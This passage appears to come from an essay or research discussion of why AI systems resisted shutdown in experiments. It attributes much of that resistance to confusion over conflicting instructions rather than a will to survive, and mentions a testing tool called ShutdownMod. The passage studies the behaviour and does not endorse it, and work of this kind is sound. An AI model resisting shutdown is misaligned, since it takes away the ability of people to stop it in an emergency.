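The last reason supports Thorstad's earlier argument that a request can change what an agent prefers. It also suggests that much of the resistance came from confusion about conflicting instructions, which is easier to fix than a desire to survive. But developers can't rely entirely on clear instructions, because people who need to stop an AI in an emergency may not have time to explain themselves well. The second reason will weaken as researchers test more tasks, which *ShutdownMod* makes much easier.
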